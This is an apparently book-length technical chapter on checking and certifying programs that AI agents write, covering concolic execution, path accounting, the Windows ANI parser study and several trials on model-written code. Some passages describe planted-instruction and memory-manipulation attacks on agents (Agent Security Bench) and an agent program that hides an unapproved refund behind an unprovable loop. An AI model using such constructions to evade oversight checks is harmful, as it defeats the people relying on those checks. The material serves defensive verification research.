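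The formulas are a translation of the program, so a mistake in them could produce a proof about the wrong program. Before running Z3, FCP evaluates the formulas on every input in its scope and compares the results with those of the real code. For the checkout function with the free-shipping rule, this takes about 1.36 million calls and about a second. FCP also checks that the rule's two versions, a monitor and a formula, give the same verdict at every step of the recorded runs. Any difference in either comparison blocks the proof.

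Z3 then searches the inputs' full declared ranges for a violation, using as many calls as the rule compares. Either refund rule needs one call, while "adding items never lowers the total" needs two calls with different carts. If a function keeps no state between calls, any violation would already appear within the number of calls the rule compares, so there is no need to search longer sequences.

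If Z3 finds a violation, FCP runs the real code on those inputs and reports a failure only if the monitor rejects the trace. A mistake in the translation therefore can't cause a false alarm. A proof depends on more. Shashank shows that it covers every input in the declared ranges under these conditions:

- The translated program agrees with the real code on all those inputs, including the ones outside the scope.
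- The formula for the rule agrees with the monitor on every possible trace.
- Z3 is right when it answers that no violation exists.

For the last condition, FCP gives each such formula to a second solver, cvc5, which confirmed all 1,528 proofs in the main evaluation. The first two conditions rest on the comparisons within the scope, which Shashank describes as evidence short of a proof. The argument therefore still depends on the uniformity hypothesis, but now for the translator instead of the agent's program. This is an improvement if many programs go through the same translator, because each one is another chance to find a mistake in it, while an agent's program may run only once.

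FCP reduces one source of such mistakes by using Python's results for character tests. For `isdigit`, it records what Python returns for each of the 256 characters an input can contain. A translator that treated only 0 to 9 as digits would have missed the superscript digits that one faulty card-masking function accepted.

Code that keeps state between calls needs another step, because a sequence of calls can have any length. FCP looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true of a new object and remains true after every call. For an object that stops the day's refunds at 100,000 cents, "the total is at most 100,000" is an invariant, and it proves the cap for any number of refunds. If FCP can't find an invariant that implies the rule, it checks all sequences up to a fixed length and labels the result bounded. In Shashank's tests, three faulty versions of a gift-card program had balances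 that drifted. Rules that held for every sequence of up to ten calls failed at calls 21, 41 and 4,155.

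## Running the exploration and accounting for every path

A person can list the refund program's paths by reading a dozen lines. For longer programs, the checker has to find the paths itself. It also has to record what happened to each one, because a single path it couldn't run invalidates the proof.

### Turning one branch at a time

The checker can start with any input. It runs the program, notes which way each branch went, and asks a solver for an input that goes the other way at one of them. It repeats this until it has dealt with every branch:

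```python
def explore(first_input):
    record = []
    todo = [(first_input, [])]
    while todo:
        inputs, expected = todo.pop()
        path, verdict = run_and_record(inputs)
        record.append((path, verdict))
        if path[:len(expected)] != expected:
            record.append((expected, "unresolved"))
            continue
        for i in range(len(expected), len(path)):
            turned = path[:i] + [negate(path[i])]
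            answer = solve(turned)
            if answer is IMPOSSIBLE:
                record.append((turned, "infeasible"))
            elif answer is UNKNOWN:
                record.append((turned, "unresolved"))
            else:
                todo.append((answer, turned))
    return record
```

The function `run_and_record` runs the real program on ordinary values, with stand-ins for the tools. It also keeps a symbolic version of each value, so it can express every branch condition in terms of the inputs. Researchers call this combination of concrete and symbolic execution *concolic execution*.

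The list `expected` contains the conditions the solver had to meet when it produced the input. The checker flips only the branches that come after these conditions, so it doesn't look for the same path twice. If a run departs from `expected`, the symbolic version doesn't match what the program does, and the intended path stays unresolved.

Suppose the checker starts the refund program with a shipped order, and the solver keeps the old values wherever it can:

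| Run | Order | Path | Conditions that the checker negates | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shipped, 10 days, 5,000 cents | 5 | not lost; not delivered | one lost, one delivered |
| 2 | delivered, 10 days, 5,000 cents | 2 | age at most 30; amount at most 10,000 | one of 31 days, one of 10,001 cents |
| 3 | delivered, 10 days, 10,001 cents | 3 | none left | none |
| 4 | delivered, 31 days, 5,000 cents | 4 | none left | none |
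| 5 | lost, 10 days, 5,000 cents | 1 | none left | none |

Five runs and four solver queries cover all five paths, but the lost order is small, so every run passes the approval rule. To find the fault, the checker also has to record the monitor's comparisons. In run 5, the refund is not over 10,000 cents when the monitor checks it. Negating that condition produces a lost order over 10,000 cents, and a sixth run with that order fails. Three other negations have no solution. One would need an amount both at most 10,000 and over 10,000, and the other two would need a refund of the order's amount to exceed that amount.

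This kind of search comes from *DART* (2005) by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen. Their tool works out a program's inputs from its source code, starts with random values and steers later runs down other paths. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented KLEE in 2008. It forks at each branch, as King's system did, and researchers still compare new tools with it. Li, Meng and Duck point out in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) that KLEE can finish an unbounded loop only with a limit on the number of iterations.

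### Blocking each path once found

If a program has no loops, the checker can encode all of it as one formula. *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (Christ, Hoenicke and Schäf, 2012) describes a formula with a variable for each block of code, which is true if the run visits that block. A solution therefore gives an input and the path it follows. The checker saves the input as a test, adds a clause that rules out exactly this combination of blocks, and runs the solver again. When no solutions remain, the checker has one input for every feasible path.

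For the refund program, the solver finds five solutions, and the sixth query has none. That last answer rules out all the infeasible paths at once, whereas the search in the previous section needs a separate answer for each impossible turn. But if the last answer is "unknown", the checker can't determine how many paths remain or where they are.

Loops have to be unwound first. Christ and colleagues replace each loop with a fixed number, *k*, of nested copies of its body. Every run of the unwound program is also a run of the original, but the formula omits, without warning, any run that needs more than *k* rounds. A certificate covers every input only if the solver also shows saturation, meaning that no input can start another round after the last copy.

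### Four ways for a path to end

Every path, or group of paths behind a branch that the checker couldn't turn, ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What the checker knows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Run and passed | The monitor accepted the trace | The path counts towards the certificate |
| Run and failed | A concrete input breaks the rule | No certificate, whatever the other paths do |
| Shown infeasible | A solver proved that no input meets the condition | No run necessary |
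| Unresolved | The solver timed out, the program used an unsupported operation, or the run reached a bound | No certificate |

The original refund program, explored together with the monitor, has five passes, one failure and three infeasible entries. The repaired program has six passes and four infeasible entries. Nothing is unresolved, so the checker can issue a certificate.

Now suppose the shop lets managers put an override code in an order's note, and the program stores only a hash of the code, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse. After fetching the order, the repaired program does this:

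```python
    if sha256_hex(order.note) == OVERRIDE_HASH:
        refund(order_id, order.amount)
        return
```

To reach the second line, the solver would have to find a note with the right hash. It reaches its time limit without finding one, so the path stays unresolved. The checker has run six of the program's seven paths, and all six passed. The missing path is the only one that can refund any amount without calling `ask_human`, so a report of "86% path coverage, no violations" would be falsely reassuring.

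The percentage can be even more misleading. A tool that counts only the paths it has found reports six out of six, or 100%. It also can't compute the true total, because one unresolved branch may lead to hundreds of paths. A certificate should therefore list the unresolved conditions instead of a percentage.

Some tools miss the gap because, when they reach a function they can't express symbolically, they continue with the concrete value from the current run. The checker then treats the hash as a constant and the branch as independent of the input, so it never tries the branch's other side. For a certificate, the checker has to record each such substitution as unresolved, because a pass on that path covers only the value the program used.

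The shop can often resolve such a path by changing the program. Here it could move the hash comparison into a tool, `check_override(order.note)`, whose stand-in returns true on one path and false on another. The checker then reaches the refund, and the monitor rejects the refund for a large order. If a manager's code should count as human approval, the shop has to say so in the rule.

### Too many paths

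Even if every query succeeds, there may be too many paths to run. In *Growing A Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing*, Vikram, Padhye and Sen (2021) describe a compiler for a small teaching language that executes 12,274 conditional jumps to compile one six-line program. They therefore ruled out exhaustive symbolic execution even for small inputs. Four remedies can reduce the number of paths, but each works only under a particular condition.

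*Merging states* combines paths that reach the same point in the program. Suppose one path refunds an order and marks it as paid, while another does neither. An exact merge keeps both possibilities, "refunded and marked" or "neither", and continues as a single path. This reduces the number of runs but gives the solver a longer formula. A looser merge might record only that the order may be refunded and may be marked. It still covers every real case, so a proof from it is valid, but it also allows an order that is refunded and not marked, so the checker could report a violation that can't happen.

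*Summarizing functions* avoids exploring a function again each time the program calls it. Godefroid proposed this in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* because running every feasible path doesn't scale to large programs. Christakis and Godefroid (2015), in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, illustrate it with a function `is_positive(x)` that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others. Its summary is

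(*x* > 0 ∧ *ret* = 1) ∨ (*x* ≤ 0 ∧ *ret* = 0)

where *ret* is the returned value. A program applies this function to 100 numbers and reports an error if exactly three are positive. It has 2<sup>100</sup> paths through the loop, but four tests are enough: two for the branches of `is_positive`, and two for the final test, with the solver using 100 copies of the summary.

The summary has to include every path through the function and everything that can affect its caller or the monitor, including tool calls. Christ and colleagues build their summaries from only the runs found so far. Such summaries can show that an execution is possible, but not that one is impossible, so when their method finds no execution, it has to extend a summary.

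*Pruning repeats* means skipping a path that an earlier state already covers, as the eBPF verifier does. Here, the state includes the monitor's state. If part of the earlier exploration is unresolved, the skipped path is unresolved too. Approximate checks for whether a path is covered take less computation and may be acceptable for finding bugs. Christakis and Godefroid turned off several such shortcuts in their tool when they wanted a proof, because the shortcuts could skip paths that mattered.

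*Checking one loop round* works when no round affects another. The repaired program has 72,559,411 paths when it loops over at most ten orders. For the approval rule, checking six paths is enough, because each round fetches its own order and approvals from earlier rounds can only make the monitor more lenient. If one round is safe for every possible order, the loop is safe for any number of orders.

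This argument fails for the shop's cap of 100,000 cents on automatic refunds per run, because the monitor has to carry a running total from one round to the next, even though the program carries nothing. A check of one round passes, but eleven rounds can exceed the cap.

The checker can repair the argument by treating the running total as another input to the round. It then checks whether a round that starts with a total of at most 100,000 cents can end above that cap. This program allows it, since a total of 95,000 and a refund of 10,000 give 105,000. If the agent changes the program to keep its own total and refund an order only when the new total stays within the cap, no round can end above it. The checker also has to show that the program's total always equals the monitor's. Together these facts form an invariant, so checking one round is enough again.

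### Exploring a Windows cursor parser

Christakis and Godefroid applied exhaustive exploration to the ANI parser, which Windows uses on more than a billion PCs to read animated cursors, such as the spinning ring. In 2007 Microsoft had to release an emergency patch for a security flaw in the parser. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* reported that SAGE, a concolic tool for compiled programs, detected the flaw, which extensive random testing and static analysis had missed. In their later study, Christakis and Godefroid wanted to find out whether the parser was now free of such flaws.

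The rule was that no cursor file may make the parser access memory outside the space reserved for it. Accesses that don't depend on the file were exempt, since an attacker can't control them. To check the rule, SAGE added a condition at each memory access that depends on the file. Suppose a function writes to position *x* of an array with ten elements. A run with *x* = 1 is harmless, but the tool records the condition 0 ≤ *x* < 10, negates it and gets a new input, such as one with *x* = −1 or *x* = 10. This is the same idea as recording the monitor's comparisons in the refund program.

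At least 350 functions take part in displaying a cursor, and at least 110 of them read bytes from the file. Christakis and Godefroid concentrated on 47 functions in one Windows library, which do about 80% of the parsing, and explored the lower-level functions as part of whichever of the 47 called them. They allowed 12 hours for each exploration and worked in three stages:

| Stage | Method | Functions verified |
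|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore each function on its own, starting with the lowest | 34 |
| 2 | Fix the number of loop rounds | 1 |
| 3 | Summarize lower functions and explore from the top | 12 |

In stage 1, a second tool, MicroX, ran each function in isolation and supplied memory and inputs as the function needed them. Most results held for any caller, but the size of a caller's buffer can't be determined from the function alone. If a function writes to position *x* of a buffer whenever *x* is from 0 to 9, its summary has to require that the buffer extends past *x*. When a caller passes a buffer with five elements, the solver can find a violation such as *x* = 7.

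The function in stage 2 contains two loops, one over the animation's frames and one over its steps. The file stores each count in four bytes, so each loop can run up to about four billion times. But once both counts are fixed at any values of 1 or more, the loops have only four paths in total. Other loops were harder to control, so Christakis and Godefroid had to limit each frame to one image and the whole file to 110 bytes.

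In stage 3, five summaries were enough to bring the remaining functions within reach. They stayed simple because the main components mostly report only success or failure to their callers. Even so, the work grew steeply with the size of the file:

| File size in bytes | Paths through the top-level function | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 81 |
| 80 | 73 | 303 |
| 90 | 358 | 1,208 |
| 100 | 1,297 | 4,002 |
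| 110 | 8,081 | 25,621 |

The run in the last row took just over seven hours. If another ten bytes increased the time by the same factor, a 120-byte file would take almost two days.

SAGE reported every processor instruction it couldn't express symbolically, every solver timeout and every run that left its expected path. A function counted as verified only if none of these occurred. At first, some runs left their expected paths because standard functions such as `malloc`, which reserves memory, can behave differently depending on how data is laid out in memory. Christakis and Godefroid wrote their own summaries for those functions.

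The parser also broke the rule. In several places, a file could declare its images to be smaller than they were, so the parser reserved too little memory and then accessed data beyond it. Microsoft fixed these errors, which were probably hard to exploit. Other violations were harmless because Windows always reserves at least eight bytes. In one function, the programmers deliberately let the parser read too far and catch the resulting error. The proof holds only if the real bugs are fixed and the other violations are ignored.

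The result therefore covers only the 32-bit Windows 7 parser, files of at most 110 bytes and one image per frame, and it assumes that the tools are correct. The size limit excludes ordinary cursors, because a cursor of 32 by 32 pixels needs 128 bytes for its pixels alone, even in black and white. Christakis and Godefroid concluded only that further security-critical overflows were unlikely. Still, the project took just three months and needed no annotations in the code. It also showed that about ten bytes of the file, together with the file's size, control every loop that depends on the input. In an agent-written program, the equivalent values would be the ones to set and enforce limits on.

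### Letting a language model help with the search

Language models can help where solvers and symbolic tools struggle. Luo, Zhao and colleagues present ConcoLLMic in *Agentic Concolic Execution*. It follows much the same loop as DART but uses a model for most steps. The model adds logging statements to the source code. One agent then chooses a branch to flip and describes the conditions this requires in ordinary language, code or logic. Another looks for an input that meets those conditions, and can use Python and the Z3 solver. ConcoLLMic runs the program on the new input and keeps the input if the run reaches the intended lines or any other code that earlier runs had not reached.

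On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered between 115% and 233% more branches on average than four conventional tools, including KLEE. It covered 81% more than AFL++, which mutates inputs randomly, guided by coverage. In these programs and four others written in mixed languages, it found 11 previously unknown bugs. In one test, to reach code in the calculator `bc` that runs only when the system is out of memory, the agent wrote a stand-in for `malloc` scripted to fail after a set number of calls. A checker could use a model in the same way to propose tool failures that the shop forgot to script.

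ConcoLLMic's inputs cost $0.21 and took 69 seconds each on average. On `bc`, the conventional tool SymCC was about 800 times faster, but ConcoLLMic needed an average of only 31 well-chosen inputs to match the best conventional tool's final coverage. The price matters more for exhaustive exploration, since generating inputs one after another for the cursor parser's 8,081 paths would take more than six days and cost about $1,700 at these rates. So it makes sense to call a model only for branches that the solver leaves unresolved.

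Li and colleagues replace the solver with a language model. Their tool, AutoExe, groups paths that visit the same parts of the program, regardless of how often they go round a loop, so even an unbounded loop gives finitely many groups. For each group, it removes the code that doesn't affect the property and asks the model whether the property always holds. Across seven models, average accuracy rose from 86.4% with the whole program in the prompt to 91.1% with AutoExe on 85 Python tasks, and from 65.9% to 72.4% on 31 harder tasks in Python and C. Splitting the work didn't always help, and Gemma3-27B did worse on both sets. These were mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher. But AutoExe concludes that a property holds when the model finds no group that breaks it, so one wrong answer can make that conclusion false.

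One run shows whether a model's input follows the intended path. If the model claims instead that the path is impossible, there is no input to run, so the path stays unresolved until a solver proves the claim. Failed attempts to reach a branch are only weak evidence that it is unreachable. Luo and colleagues examined 50 failures on an audio encoder and found that only 18 of the target branches were unreachable. In 15 cases the program hit a bug before reaching the branch, in another 15 the model made a mistake in the conditions or the input, and two runs timed out.

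Adding Z3 doesn't solve this problem if the model writes the formula, because the model can misread the code. Suppose the model translates the condition `order.amount <= 10_000` as "under 10,000", and the formula tests whether an order of exactly 10,000 cents can reach the refund. Z3 will correctly find that the formula has no solution, but the program does refund that order. The proof has to start from the conditions that the checker recorded as the program ran. ConcoLLMic can't guarantee that this record is correct, because it depends on the model's logging statements. When ConcoLLMic reported that an input had reached its intended lines, an independent coverage tool confirmed this in 84% of cases. Luo and colleagues state that concolic execution based on language models can't be used for program verification.

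## What trials on AI-written code have found

Five studies have applied these methods, or close relatives of them, to code that language models wrote. Some ran the code, some proved properties of it, and some did both. A faulty program can get past such a check for four reasons, all of which occurred in these studies: the rule may specify the wrong behavior, the chosen values may miss the inputs that cause the fault, the violation may lie beyond the bound, or the checker itself may be wrong.

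### A checkout function that cannot follow all its rules

The most detailed results come from FCP, which both runs code and proves properties of it. Shashank, its only author, released them as a preprint in November 2026. Each of the ten programming tasks was a short request containing one deliberate contradiction. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) each wrote the code and their own tests, and kept working until the tests passed. Two separate copies of Opus, which saw neither the code nor each other's work, translated each request into formal rules.

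FCP certifies a rule for a program only if the program passes both translations on every input in the scope, the two translations mean the same thing, the rule is not part of a contradiction, and nobody has marked the rule's wording as ambiguous.

One of the tasks is the checkout function, where shipping is free from $50 but adding items must never lower the total. Below $50, shipping costs $4.99. All three models noticed the contradiction and mentioned it in their replies, but they resolved it in different ways:

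| Model | Own tests passed | What its code does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 134 | charges $4.98 for shipping on an order of $50.00 | shipping |
| Sonnet | 196, plus one expected failure | lets the total fall from $54.98 to $50.00 when the order grows from $49.99 to $50.00 | adding items never lowers the total |
| Opus | 745 | charges only $0.02 for shipping on an order of $49.98 | shipping |

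A shop might accept any of these, but each model's tests check the solution that model chose. When run on other versions of the function, up to 212 of 745 tests failed.

FCP certified none of the three violations. It left the requester with three questions: which rule to relax at $50, whether the $50 refers to the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. No contradiction in the request forced the models to treat discounts differently, but Haiku and Opus compare the discounted price with $50, while Sonnet uses the price before discounts. If the requester decides that the total may fall at the threshold, FCP certifies Sonnet's code on all eight remaining requirements.

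### Three false certificates

In each of the other nine tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way. For example, one request required the program to keep retrying a payment until it succeeded, but also to make at most three attempts, and all three programs stopped after three. In eight of the nine tasks, the models' programs gave identical answers on every call or run in the scope, so comparing them would have revealed nothing.

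Across the ten tasks there were 33 violations, and the tests written by the model that wrote the code caught none of them. The requests contradicted themselves, so all 30 programs were bound to break at least one rule. The result shows that a model's own tests don't reveal such violations, but it doesn't measure how often models break rules that are consistent. The models disclosed the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries.

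FCP wrongly certified three of the 33 violations, all in a task about gift cards. A card can hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must reject a load "that would take it over" the cap. Read literally, this rule allows a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, and the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. All three models counted the bonus towards the cap and rejected the load. Both translators of the request also counted the bonus, so their formal rules matched the code.

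An earlier step had marked the phrase as ambiguous, but only for the requirement about the cap. The phrase's meaning also determines which loads the program must accept, but the step hadn't marked that requirement. A proof didn't help catch the misreading, because the models' code satisfies the misread rules for every sequence of calls.

Shashank then added another translator, which had to adopt the interpretation that no other translator had chosen. This removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A later version held back only three correct ones. Both versions came after the failure, so they still need to be tested on new tasks.

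### How often the chosen values were misleading

For eight of the tasks, FCP could translate most of the programs into logic and compare its results on the scope with a decision about every input. Each result concerns one program, one requirement and one translation of the request:

| On the scope | Beyond the scope | Results |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | 728 |
| passes | proved for every input, or every sequence of calls | 1,517 |
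| passes | proved only up to a fixed number of calls | 11 |
| passes | fails on an input outside the scope | 7 |

The results agree in the first two rows, which cover 2,245 of the 2,263 cases. Of the 11 bounded results, four are false for longer sequences of calls, and the other seven remain open. At least 11 of the 1,535 passes were therefore wrong, or about 0.7%. This rate may not carry over to other code, because all the programs were small and most were variants that Shashank had prepared, many with planted bugs.

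FCP leaves many combinations of a requirement and a model's program uncertified in exchange for its low error rate. It certified only 9 of 27 on the checkout task, 12 of 18 on a task about student prices, and none on the rate limiter. Most of the rest are on hold until someone answers a question about the request.

A language model can often ask such questions without a solver. One test used 60 requests that researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete by rewriting 20 published programming problems. FCP finished a review of 53 and asked a question backed by a solver result on 34 of them. The same model without tools asked a question on 56 of the 60. The solver supplied a concrete example to support many of FCP's questions.

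All the models in the study come from one company, and a model from the same family helped write the reference rules that define what counts as a violation.

### Scripts that do more than the task asks

Ansible is a language for setting up remote computers. Its scripts create files, install packages and manage users, so they resemble agent-written programs more than a checkout function does. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a checker for Ansible scripts. The user's task becomes a short formal query. Without running the script, Astrogator executes it symbolically, treating the state of the remote computer as the unknown, and compares the resulting changes with the query.

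Six models each wrote ten scripts per task for 21 tasks, or 1,260 in total. Councilman and colleagues checked which were correct by running them on virtual machines with hand-written tests and inspecting the scripts for one task by hand.

| | Astrogator accepts | Astrogator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct scripts | 277 | 57 |
| 926 incorrect scripts | 70 | 856 |

The scripts that Astrogator accepted were correct far more often than the scripts overall (79.8% compared with 26.5%), but about one in five was still wrong.

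One task accounts for 49 of the 70 wrongly accepted scripts. The task was to copy a file already on the remote computer, but the scripts took the file from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if that file had suitable contents. On the other tasks, Astrogator accepted 21 of 866 incorrect scripts, or 2.4%. In all, 61 of the 70 scripts relied on some assumption that the test machines didn't meet. Astrogator lists these assumptions for the user, but the evaluation counted every accepted script without anyone reading the list.

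Another seven scripts completed the task but also did something harmful. One task was to create a file if it didn't exist, and some scripts overwrote the file if it did. Another was to restart the computer if necessary, and some scripts always restarted it. The queries specified an action for only one case, and Astrogator allows additional actions. This is the same problem as in the `*.txt` example, and a frame condition would fix it. The last two errors occurred because the checker's description of Ansible had two features wrong or missing.

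Most of the 57 wrongly rejected scripts failed because Astrogator accepted only one correct way to write something. It required the line `LC_ALL=C`, for instance, and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which also works. Such mistakes waste time but don't let a faulty script through.

The tasks were short, with at most four steps in the reference solutions, and Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves. The six models are also old. Five have between 3 and 15 billion parameters, and the sixth is GPT-4. Newer models would probably write correct scripts far more often, which would also raise the share of accepted scripts that are correct.

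### When a model writes the specification

Someone has to write Astrogator's queries, which seems impractical for a program with hundreds of functions. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a system that gives this work to a language model. The model proposes what can be assumed about each function's inputs and what the function guarantees in return. A solver-based checker then checks the result, up to a set number of loop iterations.

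One example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. The model first proposes assuming that the address being read isn't null. The checker then finds a failing case, a valid address with fewer than four bytes behind it. No caller in the program produces this case, so the model strengthens the assumption to "four readable bytes", and the function passes. Its callers must now guarantee that those four bytes are readable.

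An assumption that is too strong would hide real bugs, so BMC-Agent uses the solver to check whether any known caller can violate the new assumption, and rejects the change if one can. This check doesn't cover direct calls to the function from code outside the program.

Sun and colleagues tried BMC-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C that a developer wrote with substantial help from language models. The checker produced 3,670 counterexamples for the system's 600 functions. After removing duplicates, unreachable cases and unrealistic ones, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and a review of the source code confirmed 21 of them.

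A competing system, FM-Agent, uses a language model to judge whether functions meet their specifications. It reported 120 possible bugs on the same code, of which the review confirmed 20. FM-Agent and BMC-Agent agreed on only four functions, so each missed most of what the other found. In six of FM-Agent's bugs, one function failed to do what another relied on it to do. For example, a sound driver reported success after part of the audio had failed to play. BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs of this kind because it concentrates on memory and arithmetic. A refund program that reports success after a failed refund would have a similar fault, and a checker would find it only if someone had written a rule about it.

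The confirmed bugs are real, but there is no full list of the bugs in VibeOS, so a function that passed may still have some. BMC-Agent's filtering depends heavily on a model's judgement of whether a counterexample is realistic. On 47 of the functions, the full tool confirmed 11 bugs, but it confirmed only one when that step was removed. Better independent evidence comes from code that people wrote. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of 42 fixes based on the tool's reports.

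In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) also use a model to write specifications. The model writes a policy, which is a Python function that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. It also writes the conditions that this function must meet. A program verifier called Nagini then proves that the function meets them, but the agent's own program or plan is not proved.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks that includes planted instructions and manipulated memory, about half the attacks succeeded against agents without a defence and none succeeded against agents with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged whether each action was allowed, also stopped every attack without any proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one by one, the attacks stopped succeeding before they added the proof, so the benchmark can't show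 what the proof contributes. VeriGuard's clearest advantage was that it interfered less with legitimate work. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the simpler defence.

The proof also doesn't cover errors in the policy's arguments, which a language model reads from the agent's text at run time. Suppose the shop has a policy that provably blocks every refund over 10,000 cents. If the agent is about to refund 80,000 cents and the model passes on 8,000, the policy allows the refund. On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark where certain users are forbidden to perform certain actions on websites, VeriGuard missed 1% of the forbidden actions with two of the three models tested. Between 5% and 9% of its refusals were wrong.

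### A proof about the wrong program

An error in the checker can be worse than an error in the agent's program, because it can affect every program the checker examines. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, found several errors in their own checker, which they used to audit 174 Python programs that a language model had written to control a simulated steel mill. For each pass, the program decides how much thinner to roll a slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The audit combined a reading of the code, proofs with Z3 and tests on 207 inputs, and took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

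Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs rolls a slab thinner than its target, exceeds the mill's limit on a single reduction or specifies a negative reduction. The proofs of these three safety rules cover the declared input ranges and runs that end normally.

Another rule was that a thicker slab must not get a smaller reduction. Z3 appeared to prove this for 63 programs, but the proofs were invalid. If the tool that translates Python into formulas couldn't handle a new assignment to a variable, it kept the variable's old value. In a refund program, the mistake would look like this:

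```python
cents = 0
cents = amount_from_table(order)  # the translator can't follow this
refund(order_id, cents)
```

The translated program always refunds 0 cents, so it satisfies any upper limit, while the real program can refund any amount. The translator also skipped some `if` statements, along with any `return` inside them.

For the best-performing program, Z3 checked a constant reduction of 0 mm. With a target of 5 mm, the real program sets a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab, so the rule is false. The faulty proofs don't establish whether the rule holds for the other 62 programs.

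After the repair, the tool relied on the tests to check this rule for all 174 programs. The tests found violations in 13 of them. The best program also breaks the rule, but it passed because the test values missed the violation. The mill accepts reductions in steps of 0.1 mm, so it can remove the last 2.00 mm in one pass but not the last 2.05 mm. At 2.05 mm, the program switches to a different calculation. Two test values on either side of that switch would have exposed the drop, but 200 of the 207 inputs were random.

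The audit tool also compared one formula with itself instead of with the program, so it "proved" a rule about waiting times for all 174 programs. With the right formula, it could prove the rule for 98. Errors in the test inputs caused false alarms for another 22 programs.

FCP compares the translation with the real code on every input in the scope. This would very likely have caught the constant reduction, because the real program returns other values. But in a separate study of chip designs, an early version of FCP mixed up the assumptions of two translators and issued four false certificates. A later comparison with a reference definition of FCP's rule language revealed three defects in its compiler, none of which affected the tasks it had been tested on.

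The three valid safety proofs for the steel programs also didn't cover everything that matters. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for a simple human-written controller. The rules restricted the program's commands but not the resulting forces. On some unusual jobs, the program also got stuck, repeatedly asking for a reduction too small for the mill to carry out. This broke no rule because none required the program to make progress.

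### Where the remaining errors came from

The studies count different things, so their numbers can't be added up, but the causes can be compared:

| Study | Rule | Values | Bound | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shashank, code tasks | 3 false certificates | 7 false passes | 4 false passes | none known in the final results |
| Councilman and colleagues | 68 wrong acceptances, from unstated assumptions or extra actions | no test values in the check | no wrong acceptance traced to it | 2 wrong acceptances |
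| Sun and colleagues | 6 bugs of a kind that the tool didn't confirm | no test values in the main check | unknown | 22 of 43 reports not confirmed |
| Miculicich and colleagues | a model may misstate the conditions | not relevant to the proof | not relevant to the proof | a model may misread the arguments at run time |
| Siboni and colleagues | limits on force and torque, lack of progress | a violation in the best program | none reported | 63 invalid proofs of one rule, and a faulty formula for another |

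Errors in the values and the bound are the easiest to reduce with more computation. A solver found FCP's seven false passes, and longer runs exposed the other four. Covering more inputs does not fix a rule that leaves something out, and such rules caused nearly all the wrong acceptances in Astrogator's results. Checker errors are rarer in these results, but they are hard to notice because the output looks like any other proof. Siboni and colleagues found theirs only when they ran the audit on many programs at once.

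### Programs that act through many tools

None of these studies measured how well the method works on programs that agents write to carry out tasks through many tools. The closest tests are two of FCP's tasks in which code calls outside services. For the payment program, FCP proved every requirement except the contradictory one, for every amount and every sequence of responses the service could return. The other program places an order and must undo its earlier steps if a booking fails, using at most four calls. All three models' programs undid the steps but needed five calls. These programs use only a few services, and people or models had to describe each service to the checker.

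Shashank also tested a returns desk with seven tools and eleven rules, but there the agent chose its calls one at a time. FCP checked a 91-line Python layer that decides which of those calls go through. The layer enforced eight of the nine rules that FCP could check, whatever calls the model proposed. The ninth was part of a planted contradiction. Without the layer, the first attack the solver found was a $406 refund in the first turn.

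In 18 conversations with real models, the layer never had to block a call. Six of eight bugs planted in it would have shown up only if the model broke the rules, so testing the desk with well-behaved models would have missed them. A check that allows the model to propose anything found them before the first conversation.

The studies also leave out much of the human work. Shashank counted the questions FCP asks but not the time people need to answer them, and Councilman and colleagues didn't test whether users would notice a bad assumption in Astrogator's list. None of the studies included programs that an agent had written after reading a planted instruction.

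## What bounded exploration cannot certify, and which checks fill the gap

Every certificate so far has relied on a program with finitely many paths. In an unrestricted language, an agent could write this instead:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n += 2
refund("A-1", 50_000)
```

The loop looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, the program refunds 50,000 cents without approval. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computers have confirmed this up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true, the loop runs forever and the program never breaks the approval rule, so certifying the program would prove the conjecture.

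### Programs that no checker can certify

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps and saw no forbidden action. When he replaced the conjecture with the false claim that every square is below one million, the same test detected the forbidden action at step 1,001.

He also proves that the difficulty is general. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and then makes a forbidden refund. This program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. If a checker could eventually confirm every safe program without ever confirming an unsafe one, someone could alternate between steps of the computation and steps of the checker running on this program. Eventually, either the computation would end or the checker would confirm the program, which would show that the computation never ends. Alan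 Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computation, whether it ends, so the checker can't exist.

Violations are easier to confirm. If a program does make a forbidden refund, anyone who watches for long enough will see it. For two other kinds of rule, even that fails:

| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
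| The program never makes a forbidden call | Yes | No |
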